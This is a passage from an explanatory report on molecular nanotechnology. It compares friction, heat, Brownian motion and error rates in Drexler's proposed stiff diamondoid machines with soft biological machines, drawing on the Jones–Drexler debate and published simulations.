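For bumps 0.25 nm apart and a stiffness of 10 N/m, the limit on bump height is about 8 kT. At 1 N/m it is less than 1 kT, so stiff materials reduce friction as well as vibration. Below the limit, the atom follows the bumps smoothly and returns nearly all the energy. Above it, the atom loses about the same energy at each step however slowly the surfaces move, unless they move so slowly that thermal motion carries the atom over the bump early.

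The same rule applies to a whole part on the end of an arm. Drexler's arm, with a stiffness of 25 N/m, would start to lurch if the part it was sliding had to cross energy barriers higher than about 19 kT.

Surfaces that never catch still produce drag. Thermal vibrations travel through solids as waves, called phonons, and some of these bounce off a moving contact. The contact meets more waves from the front than from behind, and hits the ones in front harder, as a moving car's windscreen does with rain. The resulting drag is proportional to speed, and it rises with temperature because a hotter solid vibrates more.

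Squeezing a part also dissipates energy. Suppose a passing gear tooth presses on an atom until its surroundings are twice as stiff. If this happens quickly, the atom vibrates √2 times as fast and its average energy rises in the same ratio, from kT to 1.41 kT. If the extra heat escapes and the tooth then moves away quickly, the atom returns only 0.29 kT of the 0.41 kT the tooth put in. Each cycle therefore loses 0.12 kT for each vibrational mode affected. A slower tooth loses less, because heat has time to flow in and out as the pressure changes.

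Drexler's chapter on energy dissipation in *Nanosystems* covers all the speed-dependent losses above, along with the sound waves that an oscillating part sends into its mounting. It also describes a loss that slow operation can't remove. If a part may be in either of two positions and the barrier between them disappears, returning the part to a known position dissipates at least kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. This loss matters most in mechanical computers, where it occurs each time a bit is erased.

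### Cancelling the bumps

A designer can prevent catching by making sure the atoms on the two surfaces don't line up. A diamond face 10 nm square has about 1,800 hydrogen atoms. Suppose, for illustration, that each atom has to cross a bump of 0.1 kT as one such face slides over another. If the patterns match, all the atoms climb together and the total barrier is 180 kT, nearly ten times what Drexler's arm could handle. If the atoms are at random points on their bumps, some climb while others descend, and the total is only about 4 kT. Physicists call the very low friction between mismatched surfaces superlubricity.

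In a round bearing, all but the finest ripples can cancel exactly. Freitas describes a 206-atom design with a sixfold symmetric shaft inside a fourteenfold symmetric ring. As one shaft atom goes round the ring, its energy varies as a sum of waves that repeat 14, 28, 42 and more times per turn. Adding the energies of six such atoms spaced 60 degrees apart cancels every wave whose number of repeats isn't a multiple of six. The first wave left has 42 repeats, and such fine ripples are very weak because each shaft atom touches several ring atoms at once, which averages out the differences between them. A twelvefold ring would be a poor choice because its strongest wave repeats 12 times per turn, a multiple of six, and so wouldn't cancel.

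Jones accepts that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily when their crystal patterns don't match, but this mismatch doesn't remove the drag from scattered vibrations. A stray molecule trapped in the gap can also restore friction by settling wherever it fits both surfaces, so contamination would affect bearings as well as tools. Gears can't rely on mismatch in the direction they transmit force, because their teeth have to catch on each other.

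### Friction in simulated and real bearings

Nested carbon nanotubes are the closest existing structures to Drexler's sleeve bearings. Freitas and Merkle cite experiments by Cumings and Zettl in which nested tubes slid almost without friction. Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012), in *Mechanism of friction in rotating carbon nanotube bearings*, found that published friction values differed by nearly eight orders of magnitude. Some earlier researchers had calculated how the energy changed as the tubes moved past each other and reported the slope as friction, although a rotating tube recovers that energy in full. Values from studies that followed rotation over time differed by about three orders of magnitude.

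Cook and colleagues then simulated one pair of tubes in four different ways, at 300 K and between 25 and 250 billion turns a second. The results agreed to within about a factor of ten. Friction rose in proportion to both speed and temperature, and many different vibrations contributed to it. (The paper gives the tubes' lengths as 60 and 50 nm, but the atom counts show that they were 6 and 5 nm. Anyone who calculates drag per unit area from the printed lengths will get an answer ten times too low.)

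Friction is not always proportional to speed. In *Giant Wave-Drag Enhancement of Friction in Sliding Carbon Nanotubes*, Tangney, Cohen and Louie (2006) found that friction jumps when the tubes slide at about the speed at which certain vibrations travel along them, which they compared to the extra drag on an aircraft near the speed of sound. In *The dynamics of molecular bearings*, Tuzun, Noid and Sumpter simulated graphite bearings with shafts 0.4 to 1.6 nm thick and found that friction also varied with size, so a result for one bearing may not apply to another.

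Slow bearings are harder to simulate than fast ones, because random thermal motion hides the gradual loss of speed. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem gets round this. It holds that friction and random force always come together, because the same collisions with vibrating atoms cause both. Let k_d be a bearing's drag coefficient, which is the drag torque divided by the rate of rotation. Over a short time t, random torques change the shaft's angular momentum L by an amount whose average square is

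⟨ΔL²⟩ = 2kT k_d t

If the random kicks were weaker than this, drag would bring the shaft to rest, and it would end up colder than its surroundings. If they were stronger, it would heat up by itself. A researcher can therefore measure the jitter in a short simulation and work out the drag from it.

*Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* used this method on nested nanotubes and on a diamond rotor held at each end by a short carbon chain that can twist freely. For the nanotubes, 0.1 nanoseconds of jitter gave nearly the same friction estimate as watching them slow down for 1 nanosecond. The estimate also matched Cook and colleagues' result, although the tubes turned much more slowly, at 8 billion turns a second.

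| | Nested nanotubes | Rotor on carbon chains |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms simulated | about 2,000 | about 10,300 |
| Drag coefficient at 300 K (kg m²/s) | 2.9 × 10⁻³³ | 2.4 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Time for the spin to fall to 37% | 2.4 nanoseconds | 70 nanoseconds |
| Energy lost per turn at 16 billion turns a second | 0.4 kT | 0.004 kT |
| Energy lost per turn at 1 billion turns a second | 0.03 kT | 0.0002 kT |

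The rotor has about 120 times less drag because nothing slides. Merkle had suggested a similar mounting for flywheels, according to Freitas. But a chain one atom wide can't resist much sideways force, so it wouldn't replace the broad bearings that keep a positioning arm stiff. No one can yet make the rotor. In the closest experiment the paper cites, turning one bond in a crowded molecule on a surface took 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 12 kT, though a well-designed machine might recover much of that.

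### From drag to heat

The nanotube result is equivalent to a drag of about 190 pascals for each metre per second of sliding speed. A cubic micrometre of machinery with a sliding surface every 10 nm has 100 square micrometres of contact. At a sliding speed of 1 cm/s, the total drag is 190 × 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, or 0.19 nN. Multiplying by the speed gives 1.9 picowatts (pW) of heat, and a cubic centimetre of the same machinery would produce 1.9 watts.

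The table compares this with surfaces that catch and release. The comparison assumes a friction coefficient of 0.01, which is low by everyday standards, and a pressure of 0.28 gigapascals between the surfaces from van der Waals attraction alone.

| Sliding speed | Heat per cubic centimetre, nanotube-like drag | Heat per cubic centimetre, friction coefficient of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s | 1.9 watts | 2.8 million watts |
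| 1 m/s | 19,000 watts | 280 million watts |

A machine with drag similar to that of nanotubes would be usable at 1 cm/s but would need substantial cooling at 1 m/s. If its surfaces caught on each other, it would destroy itself at either speed.

Slow operation reduces heating because drag produces heat at a rate proportional to the square of the speed. Running ten times slower cuts that rate a hundredfold, but each job takes ten times as long, so the energy lost per job falls tenfold. Running slower also lowers output and gives stray molecules more time to reach a bare tool.

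### Are Drexler's friction estimates too low?

Jones wrote that Drexler's figures for sliding friction in *Nanosystems* were "much too low" wherever he could compare them directly with molecular dynamics. His example was a set of simulations that Harrison and colleagues published in 1992.

Those simulations are a poor match for Drexler's bearings. They modeled two hydrogen-capped diamond (111) faces with the same crystal pattern, and friction depended strongly on the direction of sliding. In some directions the friction coefficient also rose with load. These are signs of atoms catching on one another, which Drexler's bearings avoid by using mismatched surfaces. The simulated friction coefficient hardly changed with speed, whereas Drexler's drag is proportional to speed. The gap between simulated friction and Drexler's drag therefore grows as the machine slows down. The simulated speeds were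 also much higher than experiments could reach at the time, and the researchers warned that very slow sliding might give different results in one of the directions they tested.

Jones's example therefore applies to matching surfaces under load, which the gears, cams and clutches of a complete machine might well have. It doesn't show that a mismatched bearing has more drag than Drexler calculated. Experiments can test the simulations of matching surfaces. Gao, Cannara and colleagues (2007), in *Atomic-Scale Friction on Diamond*, compared microscope measurements with simulations for two diamond faces and several sliding directions, under conditions that caused no wear.

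The nanotube results are a better test of the bearings. Freitas applied Drexler's drag formula to a flywheel bearing 10 nm in radius and 20 nm long, with a surface speed of 120 m/s, and calculated a power loss of 25 pW. This is equivalent to a drag stress of 1.4 pascals per m/s of sliding speed, about 1/130 of the value for the simulated nanotubes. With nanotube-like drag, the flywheel would lose half its energy in under three milliseconds, instead of the third of a second Freitas calculated.

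Part of the gap comes from a difference in stiffness, not an error in Drexler's formula. The flywheel's bearing has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m spread over about 1,260 square nanometres. If nanotube walls interact like layers of graphite, they are roughly seventy times as stiff for the same area, and a stiffer contact transmits more vibration and so produces more drag. A fair comparison would put the nanotubes' own size and stiffness into the formula. Until someone publishes one, it is sensible to treat Drexler's drag figures as possibly a hundred times too low, and to check whether a design would still work if they were.

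### The dispute over sliding rods

The same question came up in an online argument about Drexler's mechanical computer. The computer, which both sides call rod logic, represents each bit by the position of a thin sliding rod. Knobs on the rods block or allow the movement of other rods that cross them. Drexler's reference design has a million of these crossings, or gates, and about 100,000 rods in a cube 400 nm wide. Freitas gives its total power as about 60 nanowatts and its loss per gate as 0.013 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle, about 0.003 kT.

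A critic objected that Drexler had calculated how heat makes a rod vibrate internally but not how it makes the whole rod slide back and forth. Applying the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to Drexler's own friction figures, the critic estimated that a rod would typically drift by around 0.7 nm during a cycle, the distance that counts as an error in the design.

This is plausible for a loose rod. A diamond rod 100 nm long with a cross-section of one square nanometre has a typical thermal speed of 3.4 m/s along its length. At that speed it would drift 0.7 nm in about 0.2 nanoseconds, well within a cycle of about one nanosecond.

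A defender replied that the rods aren't loose. Drexler gave them alignment knobs that press against stops and limit how far they slide, and this contact can be much stiffer than the spring that drives the rod. The defender added that, by the critic's reasoning, a rod with one end covalently bonded to the frame would still drift 0.7 nm, which would snap the bond, yet heat doesn't normally tear molecules off solid surfaces.

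The critic conceded that the original claim "isn't true if the mechanism works as described", but pointed out that whatever holds the rod also vibrates. The critic also argued from quantum mechanics that holding an object within a distance Δx, with a mechanism that responds at a rate B, produces random forces of at least ħB/2Δx. For 0.7 nm and ten billion responses a second, the defender calculated a force of about 10⁻¹⁵ newtons, a million times smaller than the nanonewton forces that drive the rods. The critic preferred a faster response and a smaller Δx, which raise the force about a hundredfold but leave it far below a nanonewton.

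The critic's remaining objection was that Drexler's friction figures are too close to the quantum limit to be believable, and the critic no longer argued that noise would push the rods out of place. The critic estimated that the figures match the lowest energy loss possible in a flawless block of diamond at that frequency, and that rods that slide and collide should lose about a thousand times more. A later estimate from the critic put the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure.

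The defender was right that extra friction doesn't make a held rod stray further on average, because friction also damps the motion caused by the stronger random forces that come with it. Even with a soft stop of stiffness 1 N/m, the standard deviation of the rod's position is 0.064 nm, and the chance of finding the rod 0.7 nm away is around 10⁻²⁶. Noise matters more while a rod is moving between stops, because the rod could arrive late.

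The critic's point about friction is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with the gap between Drexler's formula and the nanotube simulations. *Low-Dissipation Nanomechanics* (2025) reports vibrating devices of single-crystal silicon carbide that lose as little as three ten-millionths of their energy per swing. Their damping is less than a tenth of that in any earlier crystalline silicon carbide device. This shows how little energy a good crystal can lose internally, but it doesn't settle the question of friction, because nothing in the device slides.

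If friction were 1,000 times higher, the computer would have to run about 32 times slower to produce the same heat, assuming all its losses come from drag. A rate of a billion cycles a second would fall to about 30 million. The critic agreed that a rod computer would eventually work if its designer kept making it larger and slower, but doubted that it could compete with transistors.

### From one bearing to a whole machine

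Drag should rise with speed in complete machines as it does in single bearings, because this relationship depends on what happens at each contact. The size of the drag is less certain, because the rotor and nanotube simulations hold some atoms in fixed positions and so leave out much of the energy that a real bearing would send into its mounting as sound. They also omit the working load that would press the surfaces together.

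Gear simulations have a different weakness. According to Freitas and Merkle, the simulated NASA and Caltech gears and pumps kept running well above their design speeds. But a very fast run can cause vibrations that wouldn't occur in normal use, so it is a poor guide to how much heat these devices would produce at their intended speed.

Gearing also makes some parts move much faster than the tip of the arm. *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA* gives Drexler's estimate that friction in his telescoping arm dissipates about 0.1 pW when the arm moves at 1 cm/s with no load, or roughly 1,400 watts per cubic centimetre. One turn of the drive shaft extends the arm by only about 0.0007 nm, so the shaft would have to turn 14 billion times a second to extend it at 1 cm/s. At that rate, a nanotube bearing 5 nm long would produce 22 pW of heat, over 200 times the estimate for the entire arm. Even the rotor on carbon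 chains would produce 0.19 pW. Either the estimate is for a movement that needs less gearing, or it is far too low.

Chemical reactions add to the heat from friction. A carbon-pair transfer that releases 63 kT would add 0.26 pW at a million operations a second, more than Drexler's estimate for all the friction in the arm. Better bearings wouldn't reduce this heat, although a machine might recover some of the energy by letting the reaction push on its drive.

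Jones warned that even modest friction could heat parts enough to make their surfaces unstable. How hot they get depends mainly on how much machinery is packed together. In a ball of radius R that produces heat q per unit volume, the centre is hotter than the surface by

ΔT = qR²/6κ

where κ is the thermal conductivity. Solid diamond conducts extremely well, but machinery full of gaps would not, so take κ as 10 watts per metre per kelvin, about 1/200 of the value for diamond. At the heat output given for the arm, the centre of a ball 0.1 mm wide would be only 0.06 K hotter than its surface, but the difference in a ball 1 cm wide would be nearly 600 K. The mechanical computer produces about a million watts per cubic centimetre. One computer would barely warm up, but a ball of them 0.1 mm wide would be about 40 K hotter at its centre. Any overheating would also feed on itself to some extent,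 since drag rises with temperature.

A large machine would therefore need coolant flowing through it. According to Rintamaki, a headline claim of *Nanosystems* is that coolant can remove about 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre at 300 K. That would be ample for the arms, if Drexler's friction estimate is right, but only a tenth of what solidly packed computers would need. Slowing the computers by a factor of about three would reduce their heat to what the coolant could remove.

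Friction is much less of a problem for a minimal assembler, because it works slowly. If its arm travels 200 nm per operation and performs 200 operations a second, the tip moves at 0.04 mm/s. Even using the nanotube figure, the drive shaft's bearing would produce less than a thousandth of a picowatt of heat.

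## Choosing between stiff machines and soft ones that use Brownian motion

The nanoscale machines in living cells are soft, wet and constantly shaking. They copy DNA, build proteins and carry cargo at body temperature, without diamond parts or a vacuum. Jones takes their success as evidence that Drexler chose the wrong kind of machine, while Drexler thinks it shows that nanoscale machines are possible and expects engineers to build very different ones.

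### How small things move in water

The smaller an object is, the more strongly drag from the surrounding water outweighs its momentum. Physicists compare the two with the Reynolds number, which is the fluid's density times the object's speed and size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. It is about two million for a person swimming at a metre per second, and about 0.001 for a sphere 100 nm wide moving at a centimetre per second.

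A sphere that small barely coasts. The drag on it equals its speed times a coefficient γ = 6πηr, where η is the fluid's viscosity and r is the sphere's radius. When the driving force stops, a sphere of mass m loses most of its speed in a time m/γ, about 0.6 nanoseconds here. A sphere moving at a centimetre per second coasts only another 0.006 nm, a small fraction of an atom's width.

The water also keeps the sphere moving. Heat gives it a typical speed of 9 cm/s along any one line, or nearly a million times its own width every second, but collisions change its direction so often that it makes little progress. In a time t it typically ends up √(6Dt) from where it started, so going twice as far takes four times as long. Here D = kT/γ is about 5 square micrometres per second, which gives a distance of about 5 micrometres in one second. The three micrometres given earlier is the distance along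 one line.

Diffusion is therefore fast over short distances but far too slow over long ones. The sphere takes about 0.03 seconds to diffuse one micrometre, the width of a bacterium, but about 1,000 years to diffuse one metre, the length of a long nerve fibre. A commenter in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* suggested that engineers could improve on cells by linking distant parts with molecular wires, noting that neurons already do something similar where speed matters.

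Jones put the difference into equations at a debate in Nottingham, published as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005). Mechanical engineers rely on Newton's law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in water, the mass hardly matters, and the working rule is a form of the Langevin equation:

γv = F + R(t)

Here v is the velocity, F is any steady force, and R(t) is the randomly varying push from the water. A machine that obeys this rule can't use a flywheel or store energy in a swinging part, but it gets a free supply of random pushes.

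### How a ratchet turns random motion into directed motion

Random pushes are useful only if something makes one direction more likely than the other. A Brownian ratchet does this by changing the conditions around a wandering part at the right moments. For example, a track might attract a particle most strongly at dips 8 nm apart. Each dip is lopsided, with the ridge in front 2 nm away and the ridge behind 6 nm away.

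1. With the attraction on, the particle sits at the bottom of a dip.
2. The attraction switches off, and the particle wanders in either direction. Suppose its typical displacement by the end of this stage is 3 nm.
3. The attraction switches on again, and the particle slides to the bottom of whichever dip it has reached. The chance that it has passed the ridge in front is about 25%, and the chance that it has passed the one behind is about 2%.

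The particle advances about 1.8 nm per cycle on average, although its wandering has no preferred direction. The switching supplies the energy for this. When the attraction comes back on, the particle is usually partway up a slope, so switching raises its energy. If heat alone did the switching, the track would switch most readily where doing so took the least energy, and this bias would exactly cancel the drift. Cells prevent this by using fuel, most often a molecule called ATP, which releases about 20 kT when a machine splits it under cellular conditions.

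Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along stiff fibres called microtubules, uses the same principle. It has two heads that take turns gripping the fibre.

1. One head grips the fibre while the other dangles.
2. An ATP molecule binds to the gripping head. A short flexible strip then folds forward along that head and brings the dangling head's attachment point with it.
3. The dangling head jiggles about until it meets the next binding site, 16 nm ahead of where it started. An untethered object of that size would wander 16 nm in about two microseconds.
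4. The front head takes hold. The rear head splits its ATP, lets go and becomes the dangling head, and the cargo has moved 8 nm.

Kinesin takes as many as 200 steps a second, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* on the website If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. At that rate it would cover a metre in about a week. It can pull with about 6 piconewtons of force, so it does up to 12 kT of work per step, or about 60% of the energy in its fuel. Towing a 100 nm sphere through plain water at that speed takes only about 0.001 piconewtons. The inside of a cell is more crowded than plain water, but a machine this slow still loses little energy to drag.

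The motor has to lose some of its fuel's energy as heat, because that loss keeps it moving forward. If a cycle loses only 1 kT, forward cycles outnumber exact reversals by less than three to one. With a loss of 5 kT, the ratio is about 150 to one.

Kinesin couldn't work this way if it were stiff. Its stiffness along the fibre is somewhere around 0.0003 newtons per metre.

| | Kinesin | Drexler's arm |
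|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 0.0003 N/m | 25 N/m |
| Positional uncertainty σ at room temperature | 3.7 nm | 0.013 nm |
| Energy needed to pull a part 8 nm out of place | 2.3 kT | 200,000 kT |

Thermal fluctuations constantly supply energies of 2.3 kT but never 200,000 kT. A part that heat is meant to move from one site to the next therefore has to be soft, while a part meant to hold its position despite heat has to be stiff. The ratchet's need for softness doesn't extend to nanoscale machines in general.

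### How soft machines avoid mistakes

A machine whose parts wander by several nanometres can't place atoms by aiming. Cells get their accuracy from selective binding instead. Many molecules drift into a binding site. The wrong ones fit badly and soon leave, while the right one stays long enough to react. If the right molecule binds more tightly than a wrong one by an energy ΔE, the wrong one reacts about e^(−ΔE/kT) times as often. A difference of 4.6 kT gives an error rate of one in a hundred. An error rate of one in ten billion would need 23 kT, which is hard to get from a small difference in shape.

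Proofreading gets around this by testing the same difference more than once. The ribosome, which builds proteins, reads its instructions three letters at a time and picks the matching amino acid from about twenty, each delivered by a carrier molecule. Carriers that match badly usually fall off straight away. If one stays, a helper protein splits a molecule of fuel, which makes the step practically irreversible, and the carrier can then fall off at a second test before the amino acid joins the chain. If each test passes one wrong carrier in a hundred, the two together pass one in ten thousand.

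Without the fuel, carriers could enter the second stage by reversing the route they use to leave it, and the overall error rate would depend only on the binding energy, regardless of the number of stages.

The enzymes that copy DNA use a different second test. A wrong letter at the end of the new strand doesn't pair properly, so the enzyme stalls, and the loose end tends to slip into a second site that cuts it off. Other enzymes later search the finished DNA for mismatches and replace the faulty stretch. The rates below are typical for bacteria.

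| Process | Speed | Errors per unit added | Chance of an error-free product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome building a protein of 300 amino acids | About 20 a second | About 10⁻⁴ (up to 10⁻³) | 97% |
| Copying a genome of 4.6 million letters, by selective binding alone | About 1,000 a second | About 10⁻⁵ | Effectively zero |
| The same, with proofreading | About 1,000 a second | About 10⁻⁷ | 63% |
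| The same, with proofreading and later repair | About 1,000 a second | About 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.95% |

Drexler's target error rate for a minimal assembler is 10⁻⁸. The ribosome, his favourite example of positional assembly in nature, has an error rate at least ten thousand times higher than that, while the rate for DNA copying with repair is about a hundred times lower. Machines with soft parts can therefore achieve very low error rates, as long as they can test their work and undo mistakes. No system in the table comes near the 10⁻¹⁵ that Drexler wants from mature systems.

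Selective binding can distinguish one kind of molecule from another, but not one identical site from another, which limits its use in building solid objects. DNA provides a sequence against which each choice can be checked. The sites on a flat diamond face are all alike, so a soft tool drifting over the face cannot select a particular one unless that site is chemically marked or the tool is held over it.

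### Jones's argument from biology

Jones built his case against stiff machines on facts like these. The version in Physics World has roughly four steps:

1. In water at ordinary temperatures, nanoscale objects face strong drag, constant Brownian motion and strong attraction between surfaces.
2. The machines in cells exploit these conditions.
3. Billions of years of evolution have left life "highly optimized" for them.
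4. Engineers who want advanced nanoscale machines should therefore use soft materials and biological designs. Drexler's approach is the "least likely to deliver results".

The first two steps are well supported. At the Nottingham debate, Jones gave self-assembly as an example of the second. Strong surface forces would make ordinary machine parts stick together at random, but molecules in cells have sticky patches in specific places, and Brownian motion shakes the molecules until matching patches meet. Muscle also depends on Brownian motion, because collisions with water make its proteins change shape.

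The third step is more debatable. In his blog post *If biology is so smart*, Jones agreed that evolution hasn't solved every problem well, but argued that its solutions get better closer to the nanoscale. He reasoned that life needed molecular machines first, so evolution has had the longest time to improve them, and it started with a nearly clean slate. Eyes and limbs came later and had to reuse what already existed.

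His best evidence is ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, which he said converts energy with an efficiency of more than 95%. Efficiency is only one measure of a machine, however. If making one ATP stores 20 kT and the enzyme wastes 5%, only about 1 kT is left to drive each cycle forward. At that margin the enzyme runs backwards nearly as readily as forwards, and it does reverse when its power supply fails. An engineer who wanted more output from the same volume would accept more waste. The enzyme's high efficiency therefore leaves little room for another machine to do the job with less energy, but another machine might still do it faster.

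ATP synthase is also an awkward example for Jones because it looks like conventional machinery. John Storrs Hall, of Nanorex, replied at the debate that it has an electric motor and a shaft that carries torque. He said evolution never produced such mechanisms at larger scales, so the nanoscale must be a good place for mechanical engineering. Jones had already warned that biological machines only look mechanical. In the usual account of ATP synthase, heat jiggles the motor's ring back and forth, and protons that enter on one side and leave on the other make one direction far more likely. Both men are partly right, because the enzyme has a rotor and a shaft, but they are flexible and a Brownian ratchet drives them.

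### Warm water and other environments

Even if Jones is right about every biological machine, the argument only supports a conclusion about warm water, and stiff machines might still work elsewhere. He told the Nottingham audience that his statement was about the environment found in nature and was not universal. In a comment on Soft Machines, he said that the engineering question is whether diamondoid machines would be practical enough to justify the difficulty, and that he expected they would not be.

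Other critics make the stronger claim that putting a tool on a rigid arm would achieve nothing. They argue that a catalyst has to change shape to grip a molecule and let it go, so any useful tool would be as floppy as an enzyme. But chemists already use small catalysts that hardly change shape, and stiffening a catalyst can make it more active if the stiffening doesn't get in the way of the molecules the catalyst works on. In mechanosynthesis, the positioning device supplies the movement that an enzyme gets from changing shape. Cowie and colleagues used rigid tools to transfer carbon pairs in this way, although at 4 K.

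Drexler objected in an email to Jones that evolution had never been able to explore machines that work without water. Jones replied that something can be called optimised only with respect to a particular environment, and that he "wouldn't exclude the possibility" that Drexler's machines would work at 3 K in an ultra-high vacuum. He considered ordinary conditions much more interesting, partly because medicine is such an important application.

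This concession does not cover the case Drexler cares about most, a sealed, dry machine at room temperature. A reader of Jones's post made this point and called the mention of 3 K a red herring. The three environments compare as follows.

| | Warm water | Sealed vacuum at 300 K | Vacuum at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| What slows a moving part | Drag from the water | Friction between parts | Weaker friction between parts |
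| Random motion of a mounted part | Set by temperature and stiffness | The same | About a tenth as far, or more where zero-point motion matters |
| Attraction between diamond surfaces | Less than half strength | Full strength | Full strength |

Without water, moving parts can coast. The simulated nanotube bearing described earlier kept much of its spin for 2.4 nanoseconds, while an object of similar size in water would stop within a few picoseconds. Loose parts no longer wander, because no water molecules hit them, but mounted parts still shake and surfaces attract each other more strongly. A vacuum removes one of Jones's three conditions, changes another and makes the third worse. His argument from biology doesn't apply to a machine in a vacuum, but his separate objections about sticking and friction still do.

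If the machine has to work in the body, its surface is harder to protect than its interior. Jones warned that proteins in bodily fluids stick to almost any surface and can then set off an immune response and clog valves and filters. The same reader suggested coating the hard device with a soft layer. On an artificial blood cell that takes in only oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose, this layer could keep out proteins, which are far larger than those molecules.

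Jones has also argued that machines confined to cold and vacuum would have almost no economic importance. Commenters on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that a factory can supply its own vacuum and refrigeration, and that its products may work outside those conditions. Chipmakers already do much of their work in vacuum chambers. Jones's objection is much stronger for medical robots than for factories.

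### What evolution could have tried

Drexler argues that evolution couldn't have produced stiff machinery even if it would have been better, according to a summary of his paper quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*. An evolving organism changes through small, uncoordinated mutations and has to keep working and competing after each one. A designer can change many parts at once, and the intermediate versions only have to make sense as designs. A mutation that made one tooth of a gear larger would jam the gear, but a protein with one altered amino acid often still works a little better or a little worse, so natural selection can act on the difference.

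Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* objected that mutations happen in the genome, not directly in the body, so an organism could have rigid, machine-like parts as long as small genetic changes led from one workable design to another. For example, a single gene could enlarge every tooth of a gear and its partner together. This weakens the claim that evolution can't produce precise machinery at all. But a dry machine still needs a sealed chamber, a way to empty it and tools that work inside, and it's hard to see what use the first of these would be without the others.

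To illustrate the difficulty, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a device that needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 would have all five, so selection would have almost no chance to favour the combination. They also note that freely rotating wheels appear to have evolved just three times, in ATP synthase and in two kinds of microbial propeller.

They also argue that evolution is slow. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. This argument works for slow-breeding animals such as giraffes, but it is weak against Jones, whose examples evolved in microbes. At one generation an hour, 768 generations take about a month, and microbes have had billions of years. A stronger reply to Jones is that evolution had no series of small, useful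 steps leading to a dry machine, so more time wouldn't have helped.

We can therefore infer very little from the absence of stiff, dry machines in nature about how well they would work, and their absence isn't evidence in their favour either. Proponents still have to show that such a machine works, and they can't use biology as proof. The Foresight Institute quotes Jones as saying that biology supports nanoscale machines but not scaled-down mechanical engineering.

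### Are proteins weak?

Yudkowsky has argued that machines held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, would far outperform proteins, and that a superhuman AI could build them. He describes proteins as held together by "static cling", meaning the much weaker van der Waals attraction, and has called the alternative "covalently bonded" bacteria.

A physicist objected that proteins are covalent. Each is a chain of amino acids whose atoms are joined by covalent bonds. Hydrogen bonds, the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, electrical attraction and van der Waals forces all help hold the chain in its folded shape. Some proteins, such as the keratin in hair and nails, also have covalent links between different parts of the chain. Bacteria are therefore already covalently bonded, and van der Waals forces are usually not the main force holding a protein in shape.

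Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He withdrew one of his broader statements about biology's bonds. In a footnote to the later version, Yudkowsky and Soares say that protein chains are covalent and mention the links in keratin.

The correction is right about the chemistry, and it matters because "covalently bonded" describes living cells as well as the proposed machines. But a narrower version of the comparison still holds. A folded protein is typically only about 10 to 25 kT more stable in total than the unfolded chain, less than a fifth of the energy of one carbon–carbon bond, so modest heating can unfold it. Solid protein is also a few hundred times less stiff than diamond. This difference in stiffness matters more than strength for a positioning arm. A protein arm would shake more than ten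 times as far as a diamond arm of the same shape.

Counting bonds can also mislead in the other direction. A hydrogen bond takes about 4 kT to break, so breaking 35 of them together takes as much energy as breaking one carbon–carbon bond. Fibres such as collagen get their strength from covalent chains along their length and many weak bonds between the chains.

Strong bonds also have disadvantages. An enzyme can pick up a molecule, help it react and release it because it binds the molecule weakly, whereas a mechanosynthesis tool has to break a bond of up to about 200 kT to let go. A cell can break a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, but nobody knows an easy way to take diamond apart atom by atom at room temperature. Diamond is also brittle. In *If biology is so smart*, Jones argued that small organisms usually need toughness and the ability to heal more than they need strength.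 He also said that a material's strength depends on its defects, and that it's much easier to make a long chain without defects than a perfect sheet or block.

Whether diamondoid parts would outperform proteins depends on the job. They would be better at holding still, carrying loads and surviving heat, but worse at releasing what they hold, recovering from damage and assembling themselves.

### What each kind of machine suits

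Soft machines have the advantage wherever the work happens in water and involves molecules that cells already handle. They assemble themselves, tolerate damage and don't need a vacuum. Jones said at Nottingham that a medical nanorobot would look something like a bacterium. He said engineers could make such machines by taking working parts out of cells, which he called "biokleptic" nanotechnology, or by using synthetic materials to copy the way cells work, which he called "biomimetic".

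Stiff machines make more sense for jobs that depend on holding a position, resisting high pressure or running hot. One example is building diamond, which requires reactive tools that water would destroy and a way to choose among identical sites. Another is Freitas's artificial blood cell, a diamond or sapphire-like sphere one micrometre wide that would store gas at 1,000 atmospheres, a pressure no protein shell could hold. Freitas calculates that the sphere would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells. It would still have to float in blood, so Jones's warning about sticky proteins applies.

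Many useful designs would combine stiff and soft parts. In cells, for example, the soft motor kinesin walks on a comparatively stiff track. Physics World (2004) describes an artificial example from the laboratories of Carlo Montemagno and Harold Craighead. The researchers mounted rotary motors taken from ATP synthase on nickel posts 200 nm tall and attached a metal propeller to each motor. When they added ATP, the propellers turned only a few times a second, while the motor alone can exceed a hundred turns a second. The propellers were slow because they were 750 to 1,400 nm long, far larger than the motors, and drag on a rotating rod grows roughly with the cube of its length.

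Drexler's sorting rotor is also a hybrid, since it relies on Brownian motion to fill its pockets but controls where each molecule goes after that.

The soft approach could also lead to the stiff one. Drexler has always favoured starting with soft, water-based machines and using them to build stiffer ones. In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones agreed that engineers should pursue the soft approach first. The two men disagree about whether it will later lead to stiff, dry machines, and Jones expected experiments to settle the question.

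## Testing the calculations against atom-placing experiments

Laboratory experiments have tested much of the chemistry behind positional assembly but have barely tested the effect of heat. Researchers do most of this work within a few degrees of absolute zero, where a tool hardly vibrates, and they position the tool with an instrument far larger and stiffer than Drexler's arm. A high success rate under those conditions is strong evidence that a reaction works, but weak evidence that a small, warm machine could carry it out.

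### Moving atoms before 2025

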